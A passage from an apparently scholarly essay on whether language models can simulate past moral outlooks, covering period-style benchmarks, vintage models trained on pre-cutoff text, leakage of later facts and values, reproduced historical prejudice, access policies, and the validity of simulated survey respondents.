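Neither kind of comparison reliably catches small differences of phrasing. An 1888 medical textbook explained that "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model answering the same question called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver" of blood flow. All the words in its answer existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. That phrase also allows for other causes, whereas "real cause" implies only one. Underwood and colleagues did not expect readers or general-purpose models to notice every such difference, so they trained two smaller models to detect them.

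One of these models estimates when a passage was written, having learned from 66,000 passages published between 1700 and the 2020s. Its estimates are typically off by more than a decade, even for real prose, so the researchers don't take them at face value. They rank the error for each answer among the errors for genuine passages of similar date and length. If a model's style is right, its answers should be spread evenly through that ranking. Writing $W$ for the distance from an even spread and $W_0$ for the distance that genuine passages show by chance, the date score is

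$$f = 100\left(1-\frac{\max(0,\,W-W_0)}{0.5-W_0}\right)$$

A model whose answers all sounded later than every genuine passage would have a $W$ of 0.5 and score zero.

The other judge is trained to distinguish human prose of the period from imitations by language models. It was right about 88 percent of the time on passages kept out of its training. The researchers advise against giving its scores much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise them.

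### What the models scored

The table gives results for freely written answers from some of the models. Higher is better in every column, and genuine answers average 90 on the writing tasks.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge | Date | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
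| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong frames | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

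Scores on the writing tasks rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o, from the summer of 2024, to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 two years later. If the estimate from the human readers holds over a gap this large, a reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to GPT-4o's about 73 percent of the time. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher than GPT-5.6 on gap-filling, knowledge and date but no better on writing, so in this case knowing more about a period and matching its style more closely did not make the model better at speaking for someone who lived in it.

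To test whether the frames matter, the researchers shuffled them, giving GPT-5.4 each question with somebody else's date and social position. Its score fell by 6.2 points on gap-filling, 7.2 on knowledge and 13.7 on writing. The model therefore uses the frame, especially where the speaker's position matters most. But with the wrong frame it still scored 54.3 on writing, ten points more than GPT-4.1 with the right one. This may be partly because the wording of a question often gives clues to its setting. A model also seems able to get much of its score by sounding generally plausible for the period, without representing the particular speaker.

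Fine-tuning can improve a model's period style much more than its substance, so judging the model by its prose can overstate its improvement. The researchers tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from 160 other books of the period. Its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 and its date score became nearly perfect, but it got much worse at filling gaps and slightly worse on knowledge. Its writing score rose by 9.8 points, just short of the 11 needed for significance.

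### Why vintage models lead one ranking and trail in the other

Talkie beat Qwen 2.5 72B on every type of question when the researchers scored probabilities. When the models wrote their own answers, Qwen did better on the gap-filling and knowledge questions, and Talkie stayed ahead only on the writing tasks. The two scores measure different abilities. A model needs familiarity with prose like Basu's to give his sentences a high probability, and Talkie was trained only on old prose. It must also follow instructions, work out what the frame implies and sustain an argument over several sentences when it writes an answer.

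GPT-1914, the small vintage model from 2025, had a similar weakness. Underwood and colleagues noted that its passages were less intellectually coherent than GPT-4o's. One passage on photography includes the advice that "the exposure must not exceed one second at least". The phrasing is right for a manual of the time, but the advice makes no sense.

Instruction tuning raised Talkie's score for freely written passages from 12.6 to 32.9, but when the researchers scored probabilities, it lowered accuracy on knowledge questions from 44.0 to 25.1 percent. A researcher who wants to measure how likely a piece of advice was in 1910 may therefore do better with the base model, even though it is almost useless in conversation. Underwood and colleagues think that none of the models they tested yet provides a firm foundation for that kind of study.

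Training a model on old text doesn't guarantee that its answers will fit the intended date either. The instruction-tuned Talkie sounded on average 12.6 years too late, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades. Underwood and colleagues cite Benjamin Breen's point, from an essay in Res Obscura, that a model trained on a century of writing may have no coherent vantage point within it. GPT-6 Astra has broad information about the whole twentieth century, yet it missed the intended date by only four years.

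Reasoning models have a further advantage in free writing because they can criticise a draft before they answer. The researchers took answers that had scored below 0.5 and showed each to the model that wrote it, next to the genuine passage. Every reasoning model picked the better one between 71 and 84 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A multiple-choice test would therefore overstate these models' ability, since they can recognise a good answer they could not have written.

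The finding is encouraging, but style may partly explain it. All the rejected answers came from language models and all the alternatives from period texts, so a model could prefer the real passage because it read like human prose, even without detecting a problem with the other answer's outlook. A harder test would pair a model's weak answer with a better one from another model. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from more self-conscious reflection rather than from training that excludes knowledge of later events.

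### What pastiche looks like now

Current models rarely use obviously modern phrases when answering in a period voice. Underwood and colleagues read models' answers and found that they tend to exaggerate whatever in old prose departs from present-day social norms. In dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, models add "thees" and "thous" that don't suit the speaker, and they may make female characters exaggeratedly pious. Many Victorian women were devout, but a character who mentions Providence even when ordering coal is a stereotype. A student who met several such characters would get a false idea of how much religion governed everyday conversation.

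Other researchers expect nearly the opposite error. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which introduces a vintage model for the years 1800 to 1875, says prompted models produce "costume drama", in which period diction hides modern scientific, political and ethical assumptions. Both accounts could be right about different answers. A model might also make a clergyman's daughter too pious in her speech and too modern in her decisions. Readers would easily notice the piety but might miss the modern decisions because they would make the same ones.

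In an informal test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves, two of them genuine extracts from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, and asked it to find the fakes. It identified the one written by a language model, explaining that the sentence named no fabric or type of sleeve, mixed the fashions of two decades, and ended by praising the "light and graceful effect". A real column listed blue piqué, linen braid and Valenciennes lace, and added no such praise. The model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but they are useful to a human reader. Imitations of a period's moral writing probably lack detail too, with an imitation clergyman deploring vice in general where a real one would often cite a verse or complain about a particular public house.

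Another sign that an answer doesn't fit its period is that it explains a belief from outside. One false answer to the question about the soul begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and then summarises the doctrine correctly. The researchers reject it as too self-conscious for a theosophical magazine, whose writers would simply have said what happens to the soul. Wang and colleagues' models similarly spoke about a group when asked to speak as one of its members. Claude's imitation of the army engineer had a subtler fault. It condensed his whole argument into one ideal paragraph, and real writers rarely put their case so neatly.

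*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) points out that such faults would also distort the proposed experiment with New Woman novels, since errors in the simulated baseline carry over into any comparison with it.

### Limits of the evidence

Chronologic has the same bias towards published writers discussed earlier, and two-thirds of its questions come from the last fifty years of the century it covers. Even a model with a perfect score would still be open to the objection in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*.

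Language models also do most of the judging. Underwood and colleagues used Claude models as judges, so they did not score any Claude models, which would have required validating another judge first. A judge could also share the errors of the models it grades. If it learned the same popular image of the Victorians, it may rate an overly pious wife as convincing. The genuine answers and the written reasons for rejection reduce this risk. The human comparisons provide some check, but the readers who made them also live in 2026. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* also describes a continuing, if partial, role for human experts.

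A larger difficulty is that Chronologic has no separate score for moral outlooks. Underwood and colleagues avoided treating values as a separate subject because they think doing so teaches models stereotypes about groups. Their writing tasks therefore mix religion and colonial politics with coastal artillery and dress sleeves. GPT-5.6 could score 71.7 while doing better on artillery than on marriage, and the published averages would not show it. Researchers could check for this by scoring the morally contested questions alone, ideally asking each one under several opposed frames.

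Even that would test only whether an answer suits a given speaker. A model might write advice to wives that a ladies' magazine could well have printed in 1871, but this would not show how many of the magazine's readers would have agreed with it.

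## Models trained only on texts from before a date

Prompts and fine-tuning have to work against what a modern model has already learned. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans proposed leaving later text out of the training data instead. In the earlier example of sterilisation, a model trained only on text from before 1926 has not learned the horror that later writers expressed. If it condemns sterilisation, either people were already condemning it in writing or its makers made a mistake when building it.

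Evans mostly had other uses in mind. A model trained on text up to 2019 could show how well a forecasting method would have worked during the pandemic, and one trained on text up to 1600 could show whether a machine can rediscover Newton's laws. Evans was also attracted by the idea of conversing with a simulated person from 1700. Evans accepts that leakage can never be zero, because what people store depends on what they care about, which casts "a shadow of the future on past data". This hardly affects a test of forecasting, but it matters more for simulating morals, because later generations may have preserved the writings of reformers they admired better than those of the reformers' opponents. Even a model trained on nothing written after 1850 could therefore make the moral outlook of that time seem too much like the present one.

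Evans also expects the surviving diaries and conversations to over-represent some groups, and hopes that builders can partly correct for this when they assemble the training text. To make the conversation lifelike, Evans would first find techniques that make a model talk like people today, since researchers can check it against them, and then apply those techniques to the past. This is sensible, but a technique that works for people who nearly all write messages every day may not work for 1700, when many people could not write at all.

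### How Talkie's makers built it

Levine and colleagues released Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, which is a large amount of old print but small by the standards of modern models. Evans thought a model might need 50 trillion words.

The builders first had to keep later writing out of the training data. A catalogue may give the wrong date for a document, and a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a classifier that examines short runs of words in each document and flags documents that look as if they were written after the cutoff date.

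Such a filter can also remove writing that dates from the period. Szymon Kocur, who built the Polish models described in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked a list of supposedly modern terms by reading them in context. He found that "Polish people's republic" was a slogan used by agitators from 1905 to 1907, decades before the communist state of that name. A filter that treated the phrase as modern would have removed their writing. People with unusual moral views often needed unusual words to express them, so an automatic search for language ahead of its time may discard the dissenters whom a historian of morals wants to find. Levine and colleagues do not report which documents their filter removed.

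Printed pages also have to be converted to text, and optical character recognition (OCR) software makes many mistakes on old type. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary OCR text was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70 percent. Newer OCR systems built on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the text, so the team is developing its own OCR system.

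Random OCR errors probably don't push moral answers in any particular direction, but the remedies for them might. For their model TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard Library books with an OCR quality score above 92, which is reasonable but favours well-printed books over cheap ones. Bad pages can also be hard to correct. Kocur tried to fix twenty scanned passages by hand and had to give up on nine, where the software had interleaved two columns or stopped mid-clause. A model trained on pages like these could learn text in which an argument about drink runs into an unrelated advertisement.

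Chronologic also tested Talkie's web-trained twin, which has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation. Comparing the two helps explain a vintage model's crude answers. If both models write two blunt sentences about divorce, the cause may be the limited ability of models this size rather than the bluntness of the 1920s.

Levine and colleagues planned to follow Talkie in summer 2026 with a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. They don't seem to have released it by early December 2026, and Talkie still appears to be the largest vintage model. Other builders have extended the method to new languages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese whose makers used a language model to classify books by date. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny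 model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, attributes the modest size of historical models to a shortage of ready-to-use text. This is compatible with the trillion-token estimate, because libraries can hold a great deal of print that nobody has yet prepared for training.

### Leaked facts and leaked values

The filter missed some text from after the cutoff date. When a user asked an earlier, smaller Talkie who was president in 1936, the answer was Franklin Roosevelt, with a list of New Deal laws. According to Levine and colleagues, the released model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

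Luo and colleagues designed a test, History-Event, to measure this kind of leakage. They built it alongside TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. The test takes 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. It first measures how surprising a model finds the description $d$ of each event, in bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{BPB}(d) = \frac{-\log_2 P(d)}{\text{length of } d \text{ in bytes}}$$

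A higher score means the model found the description harder to predict. The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, as expected if the cutoff worked. But a few leaks might not show in an average, so the researchers also asked each model what it knew about 1,744 of the events. An answer passed the lenient version of this test if it added something correct to the description in the question. The strict version also required the right year.

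On the lenient version, the chat version of Talkie passed for 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it, or about nine events out of 1,025. The better of the two chat versions of TypewriterLM on the strict test passed for 20.3 percent and 0.6 percent. The later rates understate leakage, because a model that can't recall most of what it read will also fail to recall most of what leaked. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one gives a rough correction, about 1.7 percent for Talkie and 3 percent for TypewriterLM. This correction assumes that leaked texts cover later events as thoroughly as period texts cover earlier ones, and it rests on a handful of events. Even so, it shows that TypewriterLM's lower uncorrected rate is not evidence of cleaner training text.

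Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, both probably from periodicals. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue can date a periodical by the year it began, so recent issues of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* counted as text from 1789. Using the latest possible date for every volume would be more cautious.

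The passage from which the model probably learned of the Civil Rights Act credits Martin Luther King and those who joined him with bringing the law about. A question about 1964 exposed the leaked fact. If the model had picked up only the passage's approval of racial equality, no question about dates would have revealed it, because some people had been arguing for racial equality long before 1913. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their model and are hard to detect. The surest check would be to retrain the model without the suspect volumes and compare its answers to moral questions before and after.

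A model with no leakage can still mislead a user who asks about something it never read about. Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, and it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It said Poland joined the European Union in 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. Such a model might similarly interpret "gay marriage" as a cheerful marriage. That mistake would be obvious, but a question about "consent" or "abuse" could get a plausible answer based on an older meaning of the word, since both words are old and their moral meanings have changed.

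### Present-day models in the chat training

At first, Talkie could only continue a text, so Levine and colleagues trained it to converse. They started with the etiquette manuals and other period reference books mentioned earlier. Next, they had Talkie answer invented requests and trained it to be more likely to give the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a present-day model, judged better. During this stage, Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations between it and another present-day model, Claude Opus 4.6.

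The manuals are authentic, but they encourage a particular way of talking about morals. An etiquette book describes what well-bred people do and seldom mentions disagreement among them. Breen, in Res Obscura, observes that the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s, while the chat version sounds much more like the late Victorian period. Breen suggests training the same base model on transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, so that it talks like witnesses and defendants. If a user asked whether a hungry man may steal bread, the model trained on manuals might state a rule, while the one trained on trials might offer a mitigating circumstance, such as that his children had not eaten since Sunday. A researcher who had only one of these models could easily mistake the moral outlook of one genre for that of the whole era.

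The influence of the Claude models is harder to judge. Levine and colleagues admit that feedback from a present-day model inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on the web, after this stage. A slightly gentler moral tone would be much harder to notice than a listicle in text meant to sound like 1930.

The method they used, direct preference optimization, can turn a slight preference into a large change. Suppose that a model can answer a question about unmarried mothers either harshly or gently, and that the judge picks the gentle answer in a share $k$ of comparisons. If training ran to its theoretical end point, the odds of a gentle answer would become

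$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \left(\frac{k}{1-k}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Say that the model was gentle 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and that the judge preferred the gentle answer in 60 percent of comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common choice, the odds grow about 58-fold, and the model is now gentle 94 percent of the time. A minority opinion has become nearly universal because the judge mildly preferred it.

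Real training normally stops well short of that point. Levine and colleagues also report ratings of how well Talkie followed instructions, not of its morals, so the judge may have had no such preference. A researcher can look for the effect by asking the base model and the chat version the same moral questions, though the base model needs a differently worded prompt.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by restricting what TypewriterLM could learn from its chat training. Each response could contain only words found in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these responses, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. The team then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for many more responses, which left 287,860 question-and-response pairs after filtering.

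This restriction controls vocabulary much better than it controls ideas. "The husband owes obedience to the wife" has the same words as "The wife owes obedience to the husband", so a vocabulary check that accepts one will accept the other. A present-day model also wrote the initial questions, so it influenced which questions TypewriterLM would treat as normal. Even so, this seems a better starting point for moral research than letting a present-day model choose between answers, because a historian can trace the words of every response to a particular passage and check whether the response preserves the passage's meaning.

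### Why a cutoff is not a point of view

Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was and reported in Res Obscura that the median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. Talkie's answers to who was president of the United States included Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him, which fits only the winter of 1860–61. The seventy personas mentioned earlier were mostly men, often Londoners, and included physicians, journalists, gentlemen and typesetters.

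A cutoff only sets the latest date of the training text. It doesn't determine which year the model answers from, or whose views it gives. For a question $q$ that states no date, the probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the years $t$ that the model might take the question to come from:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_t P(t \mid q)\,P(a \mid t, q)$$

Contraception shows how this can distort a moral answer. Anglican bishops condemned it at their Lambeth Conference of 1908 and warned against it again in 1920. In August 1930 they accepted it in limited circumstances, by 193 votes to 67. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of writing on contraception from before 1914 approves of it and 50 percent from the 1920s does. If the model treats an undated question as coming from before 1914 with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from the 1920s, it will approve 18 percent of the time.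 A researcher who took this for the opinion of 1930 would badly underestimate approval, even though every text the model learned from was genuine.

Breen's result seems to conflict with Chronologic's finding that Talkie's prose sounds on average 12.6 years too late. The prompts may explain the difference, since Chronologic gives the model a date and Breen didn't. Without a date, the chat training probably had more influence, and one of the etiquette manuals used in it came out in 1859. If so, the median of 1860 reflects a few manuals more than the whole collection.

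Stating a date in the prompt should therefore help, and Breen found that more modern wording alone could move Talkie's poetry from a Victorian style to a 1920s one. But a date doesn't make the model answer as a single person from that time would. Evans points out that a language model combines more knowledge than any individual has ever had, and that one trained on both Chinese and Western texts from 1200 would draw on more knowledge than any library of the time held. Similarly, Talkie's answer about divorce can combine a bishop's sermon, a judge's ruling and a newspaper joke, though few people in 1930 had all three in mind.

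Göttlich and colleagues trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and, according to daily.dev's summary, cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher could look for the effect of the Depression by asking the 1929 and 1933 models whether the state owes an unemployed man a living. But the 1933 model also learned from earlier writing about thrift and idleness, which could dilute the influence of text from the Depression. A small difference between the models' answers would therefore not prove that people's views had barely changed.

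The vintage models discussed here differ in almost every respect that could affect a moral answer:

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training tokens | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | Period reference books, then Claude models as judge and partner |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | Responses limited to words from period passages |
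| Ranke-4B | Five, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | Text from before each cutoff |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | Up to 349 million | 6.7 billion | None |

If Talkie and TypewriterLM give different answers about divorce, the seventeen years between their cutoffs are only one possible reason. Differences between models in the Ranke family are easier to attribute to their cutoffs because their makers kept the design similar. Göttlich and colleagues write that models like these reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably than prompted ones, but their essay gives no measurements to support this. Their project more cautiously describes the models as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era, which is a better guide to using them.

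Breen would like models trained on a single decade. This would fix the date much more precisely but leave far less text to learn from, and old text is already scarce. Evans instead suggests labeling every document with its date, so that a user can ask one large model to answer from a particular year. That model would be trained on everything up to the present, so later ideas might still contaminate its answers. Date labels would also work well with a cutoff. A builder could label every document in a vintage model's training text, using the cutoff to exclude later writing and the labels to separate 1860 from 1930.

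### When reproduced prejudice is faithful

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur argues that output such as the antisemitic tavern-keeper described earlier shows the model has learned what period print was like, and that suppressing it would make the model less useful to historians. Kocur is right that a model of the Galician press that never produced antisemitism would misrepresent its sources. But hateful passages can still be unfaithful if they appear too often, go unopposed, or include claims that nobody made at the time.

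To see how often prejudice appeared unprompted, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4 percent). Kocur read 32 of those 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 were typical, about one in 85 of all the continuations was prejudiced, although with so small a sample the true rate could easily be a third of that or more than twice as high. Five present-day language models also judged a similar set of passages by the same written criterion. The share they classed as prejudiced ranged from 6.3 to 39.9 percent, so automatic judging is not yet a solution to the small sample.

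These rates would show whether the model is faithful only if someone also applied the same criterion to genuine passages from the same newspapers. If one genuine passage in twenty were prejudiced, the model would be understating the newspapers' prejudice, and if only one in a thousand were, it would be exaggerating it, even though it was trained only on period text.

A faithful model should also be able to produce the opposing view. The novelist Eliza Orzeszkowa defended Polish Jews in print in the 1880s, and the Warsaw weekly *Izraelita* published Jewish writers in Polish. A researcher could prompt the model with an opening in the style of either and see whether it continues the argument or returns to the stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper. About four-fifths of the Polish training text comes from one library in Kraków, so a failure might reflect what that library collected and scanned.

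Invented evidence is another problem. The larger model's passage on Galicia put the number of foreign Jews there at about 700,000, then gave 82,000 as the number of Jews the whole province had once had. The 1900 census counted roughly 811,000 Jews in Galicia. Writers of the time did use statistics against Jews, so the passage may be faithful to the genre, but a historian cannot quote its figures as claims that antisemites made.

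How an answer is presented matters as much as what it says. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), Polay and colleagues object that Talkie's bigoted output is "presented as historical truth". A chat interface removes the newspaper's title and the writer's name, so readers can easily mistake one text for the opinion of a whole population.

### Open or restricted access

Levine and colleagues released Talkie's parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, but did not release the training text at the same time. In May 2026 the Hugging Face page of talkie, the non-profit behind the model, listed three models and no datasets. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that the makers chose not to sanitise the text because they thought this would distort the historical record, but that the public demonstration has moderation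 and warnings.

In an extract on Active History, Polay and colleagues complain that the version suitable for serious research is "gated behind compute" and has no guardrails. The file for the base model is 53.1 gigabytes, and few history departments have the hardware to run it. Polay and colleagues also want the makers to release the training data and to design such models with historians and archivists.

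The demand for the training data is the strongest part of their case. Luo and colleagues could trace a leak about the Civil Rights Act to a misdated periodical only because they had the text. An outsider with only the parameters can discover that Talkie produces information about the United Nations but not which document it came from, and has even less chance of tracing a leaked attitude. Kocur has released the Polish training text, lists of the excluded documents and the rules for excluding them, so anyone who suspects that the filter removed radicals can check.

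The case for restricting access is stronger for the public. *Wieszcz-XIX* distinguishes between giving a documented model to researchers and running a chatbot that may make antisemitic statements to someone who never asked for them. Kocur recommends against any public chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation of what it is. According to daily.dev, Ranke-4B's developers plan a "responsible access framework" along with public release of their data and code. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them, and a propagandist can use a vintage model to produce large amounts of hateful prose in an authentic style.

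That danger is real but probably modest, because the original newspapers are already online and present-day open models can imitate them. Restricting access also has a drawback, because someone must decide who counts as a serious researcher. An amateur historian whose great-grandparents kept a tavern in Galicia might have an excellent reason to examine the model but no university affiliation.

Luo and colleagues say that their future releases will include warnings and guardrails. Where developers put these safeguards matters, because training a model to avoid offensive answers changes the outlook that researchers want to study. A separate program on a public website can screen answers without altering the model that researchers use. It would be even better if that program labeled offensive answers and explained their source instead of silently removing them the way the filter on the Historical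 Figures app did.

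## Simulated survey respondents and how they are validated

Researchers who simulate living people can ask the model and the people the same question, then compare the answers. They have done this many times since 2022, mostly with American political surveys. Nobody can check a vintage model's answer about divorce in 1913 this way, because there was no poll on it. The comparisons with living people are therefore the best available evidence on how far to trust simulated answers from a time before surveys.

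### Silicon sampling and algorithmic fidelity

The term "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They took thousands of real respondents from American surveys, including the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, and turned each person's characteristics into a short first-person backstory, such as "Racially, I am white. I am male." GPT-3 continued each backstory with an answer, and they compared the resulting silicon sample with the human one.

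The backstories are meant to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the population. Let $B$ be a person's background and $V$ their vote. The estimate for the whole population is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\; P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

A representative survey provides the mix of backgrounds, and the model predicts how people of each background vote. For England in 1881, the census could provide the mix, since it lists ages, occupations and birthplaces. The simulation would then have the right number of weavers, but their opinions would still come entirely from the model.

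The method therefore works only if the model gets each group right. Argyle and colleagues called this quality algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria:

1. **Social science Turing test.** Readers cannot tell generated answers from human ones.
2. **Backward continuity.** Readers can infer key facts about the speaker's background from the answer.
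3. **Forward continuity.** The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
4. **Pattern correspondence.** Ideas, backgrounds and behaviour are related to each other as they are in data from people.

"Out of One, Many" requires repeated support across different data, measures and groups, but sets no numerical thresholds. In one study, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a mix of these and human-written lists. They judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists to be human-written.

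Most of these criteria concern how an answer reads, so good pastiche could meet them. A caricature might do especially well on backward continuity, because a simulated Methodist who mentions chapel in every sentence is easy to identify as a Methodist. Only pattern correspondence requires data on what people thought, and those data are missing for 1881. Argyle and colleagues limited their conclusion to American politics, where such data are plentiful.

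### Why a correct average can mislead

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave the method what they considered an easy test. They had ChatGPT play each of 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election studies thirty times and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For the eleven groups that the real respondents also rated, the simulated averages were close to the real ones and in much the same order. But the simulated answers varied far less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

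This matters for moral questions. Suppose that 100 people in a town in 1881 rate going to the theatre from 1 (always wrong) to 5 (never wrong), and a model simulates the same 100 people.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Simulated townspeople | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Both averages are exactly 3. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is 1.92 for the real town and 0.45 for the simulated one. Two randomly chosen townspeople would be on opposite sides of the question about half the time in the real town, but only about one time in fifty in the simulation. A historian who checked only the average would call the model accurate and miss the town's division over the theatre.

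The same error can hide moral change. If the disagreement faded over the next thirty years and most people came to answer 3, the average would stay the same. If a model gave the narrow distribution for both dates, its output would show no change.

Bisbee and colleagues found that a correct average could also hide errors that cancelled out. Simulated partisans were more extreme than real ones, often by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, were warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats were. The model therefore produced too little disagreement within groups and too much between them, much like the flattening of identity groups described earlier.

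ChatGPT's answers also misrepresented how people's backgrounds relate to their opinions. The researchers estimated how each characteristic, such as age or education, related to each rating, holding the other characteristics constant. In 48 percent of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human one. About a third of those estimates had the opposite sign, so a researcher could conclude that education made people warmer towards a group when it actually made them cooler.

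Answers that vary too little also make weak evidence look strong. A researcher would need 129 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012, based on the real data, but only 16 based on ChatGPT's.

Some of the lost variance comes from how researchers question the model. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two methods using GPT-4o mini and 84 political questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The study divided people into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. In the usual method, the model answered each question twenty times as a member of a group, while in the other it directly estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

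Direct estimates came closer to the real average than role-played answers in 72.7 percent of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The two methods differed much more in spread. The standard deviation of the role-played answers was too low by 0.423 on average, while that of the direct estimates was too high by only 0.042. The researchers also measured how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. In the theatre example, this distance is 1.7 points per person, or 0.425 of the scale's length. On average, direct estimates reduced the distance by 0.107.

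This is a useful improvement, but it probably depends on text that earlier periods lack. GPT-4o mini's training data may have included summaries of this survey, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and surely included reports of many other polls. Scientific opinion polling became established only in the mid-1930s, so the training data of a vintage model with a cutoff of 1913 or 1930 contains almost no public opinion expressed as percentages. A present-day model can give percentages for 1881, but it can't have learned them from figures collected at the time, because nobody collected any.

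### Errors that belong to the machine

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers show a strong bias and low variance on each topic, and that the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next. They call this "machine bias" because it does not consistently represent any human group. Many critics expected models to favour particular groups, such as educated liberals. Boelaert and colleagues agree with the critics that models cannot replace people in opinion research, but think they are probably wrong about the reason.

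The distinction affects whether researchers can correct the errors. Write the model's error on question $q$ as

$$\text{error}_q = b + m_q$$

where $b$ is a lean shared by all questions and $m_q$ is peculiar to this one. If a model always sounds ten points too liberal, a researcher can measure $b$ on questions with known answers and subtract it everywhere else. If most of the error is in $m_q$, the correction does nothing for a new question. A researcher might confirm that a simulated Victorian population votes as the real one did, and still have no idea how wrong its views on theatres are.

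Some errors come from how the answer options are presented and have nothing to do with opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 43 models on a US Census Bureau survey and found that they favoured certain positions and labels, such as the answer marked "A". Randomising the order to correct for this made the models' answers close to random, whatever their size. A model that answers at random will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, so a good match with a group can be a coincidence.

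Results can also change when a company updates its model. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings closely followed those from April, but OpenAI upgraded the model on 25 June, and the July ratings were noticeably different. On the line of best fit between the April and July ratings, 0 in April corresponded to about 19 in July. If a researcher had simulated 1850 in April and 1900 in July, this change would have looked like fifty years of growing tolerance. Models with published parameters, such as Talkie, avoid the problem because anyone can keep the same version.

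### What larger models and fuller descriptions add

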